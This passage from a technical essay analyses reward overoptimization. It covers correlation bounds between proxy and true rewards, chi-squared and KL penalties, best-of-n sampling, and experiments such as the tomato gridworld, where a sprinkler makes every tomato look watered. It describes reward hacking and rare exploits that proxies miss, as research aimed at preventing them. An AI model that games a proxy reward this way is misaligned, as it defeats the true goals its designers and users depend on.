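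The match occurs because dividing each coordinate of the policy by √π_ref(y) and multiplying the matching reward entry by the same number leaves every return unchanged. The rescaled polytope is still a polytope, so the theorems still hold there, with different angles and distances. With m familiar responses out of N, the cosine of the first step rises from √(m/N) to 1. The rule now lets training begin with any proxy that correlates positively with the true reward.

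Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a closely related bound for problems with many steps, using occupancy measures in place of response probabilities:

true gain/σ0 ≥ (g − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²) / ρ

The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues becomes positive at the same point as the exact worst case but is otherwise a little lower. For example, with ρ = 0.8, √χ² = 0.5 and g = 0.4, the exact worst case is a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. Their bound guarantees 0.125, and the simpler bound derived first guarantees only 0.02. The simpler bound is never positive when ρ is below about 0.71.

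Laidlaw and colleagues compute the correlation over all states and actions together, so for a language model it would mix differences between prompts with differences between responses. Suppose differences between prompts account for 90% of the variance in both rewards, and the rewards' averages for each prompt are perfectly correlated. The overall correlation could then be 0.8 even if the rewards ranked the responses to every prompt in opposite orders, with a correlation of -1. Their bound would still hold, but it couldn't guarantee any improvement.

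### Estimating the correlation

To estimate ρ within prompts, the designer can draw two responses to each prompt from the reference policy, score both with the proxy and with an expert, and compute the difference between the two responses' scores under each. The estimate is the correlation between the proxy's differences and the expert's across prompts. If ρ is about 0.8, 400 prompts give a standard error of roughly 0.02.

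Random noise in the expert's scores lowers the estimate, which only makes the rule stop earlier. A bias that the expert shares with the proxy is more dangerous. If both overrate a confident tone, for example, the estimate will be too high, and the guarantee may not hold.

Laidlaw and colleagues also show that if a reward model is trained by regression on true scores and its mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, its correlation ρ with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. A slightly better bound, √(1 − ε), follows because even the best rescaling of the proxy leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the true variance unexplained. If ε is 0.1, this second bound means the angle is at most about 18 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues suggest inferring the angle from the training process, and this is one way to do it. But most reward models for language learn from comparisons, which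 don't provide a squared error against the true reward.

Wentworth's objection still applies when errors are too rare to appear in the sample. If 1,000 sampled responses contain no severe error, such errors could still have a total probability of up to about 0.3% (the usual 95% upper limit for an event with no occurrences). Suppose the proxy is perfect except on that 0.3%, where it overrates responses by ten standard deviations of the true reward. The correlation in the sample would be 1, so a designer who relied on it would never stop training, even though the actual correlation could be about 0.88.

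Proxy scores take little compute, so a designer can reduce this risk by scoring millions of responses and sending the highest-scoring ones to the expert. This would expose many exploits that a random sample of 1,000 responses would miss, but not those too rare to appear among the millions.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Best-of-n sampling shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. If scores never tie, its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for any proxy. The table gives gains in standard deviations. It assumes that proxy scores are normal under the reference policy, but nothing about the true reward except its correlation with the proxy.

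| n | Proxy gain | √χ² | Correlation needed to guarantee improvement | Worst-case true gain if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 0.93 | −1.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.3 | 0.99 | −10.7 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the guarantee is strongest at n = 5, though only slightly stronger than at n = 4. Stopping there is very cautious if the two rewards are jointly normal, since best-of-100 would then raise the true reward by 2.0 standard deviations. But the correlation alone doesn't rule out a fall of 1.9 standard deviations at the same n.

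The guarantee is even less useful for reinforcement learning, which usually moves the policy further. For any policy,

χ² ≥ e^KL − 1

so √χ² is at least 148 once the policy has moved 10 nats from the reference. If the proxy has gained five standard deviations by then, the designer can be sure of an improvement only if the correlation is above 0.9994. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the first-round collapse came at a KL of about 200 nats, where no realistic correlation would give a guarantee.

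The bound is so weak partly because harmless changes also increase χ². If a model learns to open every answer with an unusual greeting, χ² can become enormous even if neither reward depends on greetings. When both rewards depend only on certain features of a response, the designer can measure χ² between the distributions of those features instead. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version of this for rewards that depend only on the state, where the designer can ignore the actions. But for a language model, the designer would have to know which features don't affect the true reward.

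The weighted rule also doesn't distinguish a rare excellent answer from a rare exploit. An earlier example had three replies with proxy rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1, and the reference policy gave the best reply one time in a million. With a bound of 30 degrees, the plain rule stopped before any optimization. The weighted rule, which compares each policy with the reference, follows the tilt until β is about 8.2. At that point the model gives the middle reply 84% of the time and the best reply 0.1% of the time, and the proxy return has risen by 0.07 out of a possible 0.9. The rule therefore captures most of the safe improvement but stops before the much larger improvement from the rare reply.

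Laidlaw and colleagues prove more generally that, for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never becomes positive. Their theorem also doesn't cover policies that do things the starting policy never does.

### Penalties on occupancy in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues used their bound to design a penalty for training. The policy maximizes

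proxy return − λ × √χ², with λ = σ1 × √(1 − ρ²)

where χ² compares the occupancy measures of the current and starting policies. To estimate it, they trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell which of the two policies a state and action came from. The output of an ideal discriminator is the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies. Exponentiating it, subtracting 1 and averaging over the current policy's behaviour gives χ². Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy with PPO, which receives a lower reward for states and actions that have become much more common.

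They tested the method in Pan and colleagues' traffic, COVID and insulin simulators. In the insulin task, they swapped the roles of health and cost, so the true reward was health and the proxy emphasized the cost of insulin. They added a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes and a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. In the fifth task, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward.

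In the three simulators, the starting policies imitated sensible existing strategies, such as a standard model of human driving. In all five tasks, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the starting policy, but training on the proxy without a penalty pushed the true reward below its starting level.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best λ for each method. For the language model, the occupancy penalty is the same as a penalty on response probabilities, because each episode is a single response.

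| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

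The penalty on occupancy improved on the starting policy in every task. In the insulin simulator, it achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but it achieved only about 11% in the COVID simulator.

The advantage over a KL penalty on actions is largest in tasks where small changes in behaviour add up. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that none of a broad class of penalties on action probabilities, including KL, can guarantee an improvement in general. In a simplified version of their proof, the initial policy spends half its discounted time in a good state and half in a bad one. At each step in the good state, it has a 1% chance of leaving permanently, and the discount factor is 0.99. Raising that chance to 2% adds only about 0.004 nats of KL per step, but reduces the share of discounted time in the good state from a half to a third. If the proxy gives the bad state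 a higher reward, a KL penalty on actions barely discourages this change.

These results are the best evidence so far that something like the geometric remedy can help neural policies. But they don't pass the test for the remedy claim, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best λ. In the traffic simulator, reducing λ to a quarter of that value gave a true reward of −54,400, almost as bad as with no penalty.

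Their full results are more encouraging on this point than the table alone. For the χ² penalty on states and actions, a λ of 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation was the best choice in the traffic, insulin and tomato tasks, and it left the true reward about where it started in the COVID task. One fixed setting would therefore have worked reasonably well in all four tasks. In the theory, this setting corresponds to a correlation of 0.98. It doesn't apply to the language model, where Laidlaw and colleagues penalized χ² itself, without the square root.

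One of the insulin results shows that the guarantee can fail in practice. When λ equals the full standard deviation of the proxy, the penalized objective is at most zero, and the starting policy scores zero. By the theorem, any policy that scores zero must be at least as good as the starting policy under the true reward. But the median run with this λ ended at −113,000, well below the starting level of −72,600. The likely cause is imperfect training or errors in the estimate of χ², which the theorem does not account for.

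The estimate is also weakest for rare exploits. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the discriminator was accurate in the insulin simulator, where they compared it with the correct values. But to keep training stable, they capped the penalty on any one state and action, and dropped the highest and lowest 1% of values when averaging. Suppose training raises the probability of an exploit from one in a million to 0.5%. This adds about 25 to χ², but all of it comes from the top 0.5% of samples, so the trimmed average would exclude it.

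Their paper doesn't test the bound as a stopping rule, but such a test would need few extra tools. An experimenter could estimate ρ before training, track g and √χ² during it, and stop where the worst-case gain is highest. For language models, the experimenter wouldn't need the discriminator, because both networks can compute the probability of any given response.

### KL penalties and early stopping

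In practice, most designers rely on a simpler method, the KL penalty, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes as the main tool against overoptimization, along with more careful data and systems. The lecture lists three sources of error from a 2023 talk by John Schulman: the reward model can't fit preferences perfectly, it overfits its training data, and the policy optimizes it too hard. In the weighted bound, ρ reflects the first two together, and χ² reflects the third.

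Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised a policy's proxy score but did not measurably improve its gold score. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The exponential tilt suggests why. The best policy under a KL penalty lies on the path that natural policy gradient follows without one, so in this idealized case the penalty only determines where on the path training ends. It can prevent a fall in true reward if the designer picks the right weight, but choosing the weight is as hard as choosing when to stop.

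A χ² penalty changes the path itself. If the penalty is (λ/2) × χ², the best policy for a single prompt multiplies each response's reference probability by

w(y) = 1 + (R1(y) − b)/λ, or by zero if this is negative

where b is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight therefore grows in proportion to the proxy score instead of exponentially. With λ = 1, a response that scores 10 points above b becomes 11 times as likely. Under a KL penalty of the same weight, its probability grows by a factor of about 22,000 relative to a response that scores b. Low-scoring responses can reach a probability of exactly zero, so the faces of the polytope matter again, as they do under steepest ascent.

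Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models with either a χ² or a KL penalty, then used GPT-4o-mini to judge each one against the starting model. The median win rate was 52.8% with the χ² penalty and 51.5% with the KL penalty, but this difference means little with so few runs. All five χ² runs were between 52% and 54%, while one KL run fell to 11.9%, the kind of failure that a χ² penalty should make less likely.

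The difference matters most for proxies with heavy-tailed errors, for which Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can fail completely. Suppose the chance that the proxy's error exceeds x is 1/x³. Errors above one million then have a probability of 10^−18 under the reference policy. A policy that gives such responses a probability of 0.1% raises the average proxy score by about 1,500, although 99.9% of its answers are unchanged. The KL divergence is only 0.03 nats, so a KL penalty would need a weight of about 45,000 to cancel this gain. But √χ² is about one million, so a penalty on it would need a weight of only 0.0015.

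The χ² penalty can also fail if the errors have infinite variance, as they would if the chance of an error exceeding x were 1/x². The correlation ρ is then undefined, so a sample can't give a meaningful estimate of it. A designer can check for this by scoring larger and larger samples with the proxy and seeing whether the variance of the scores settles down. If it keeps jumping as new extreme scores appear, the designer has reason not to trust the bound.
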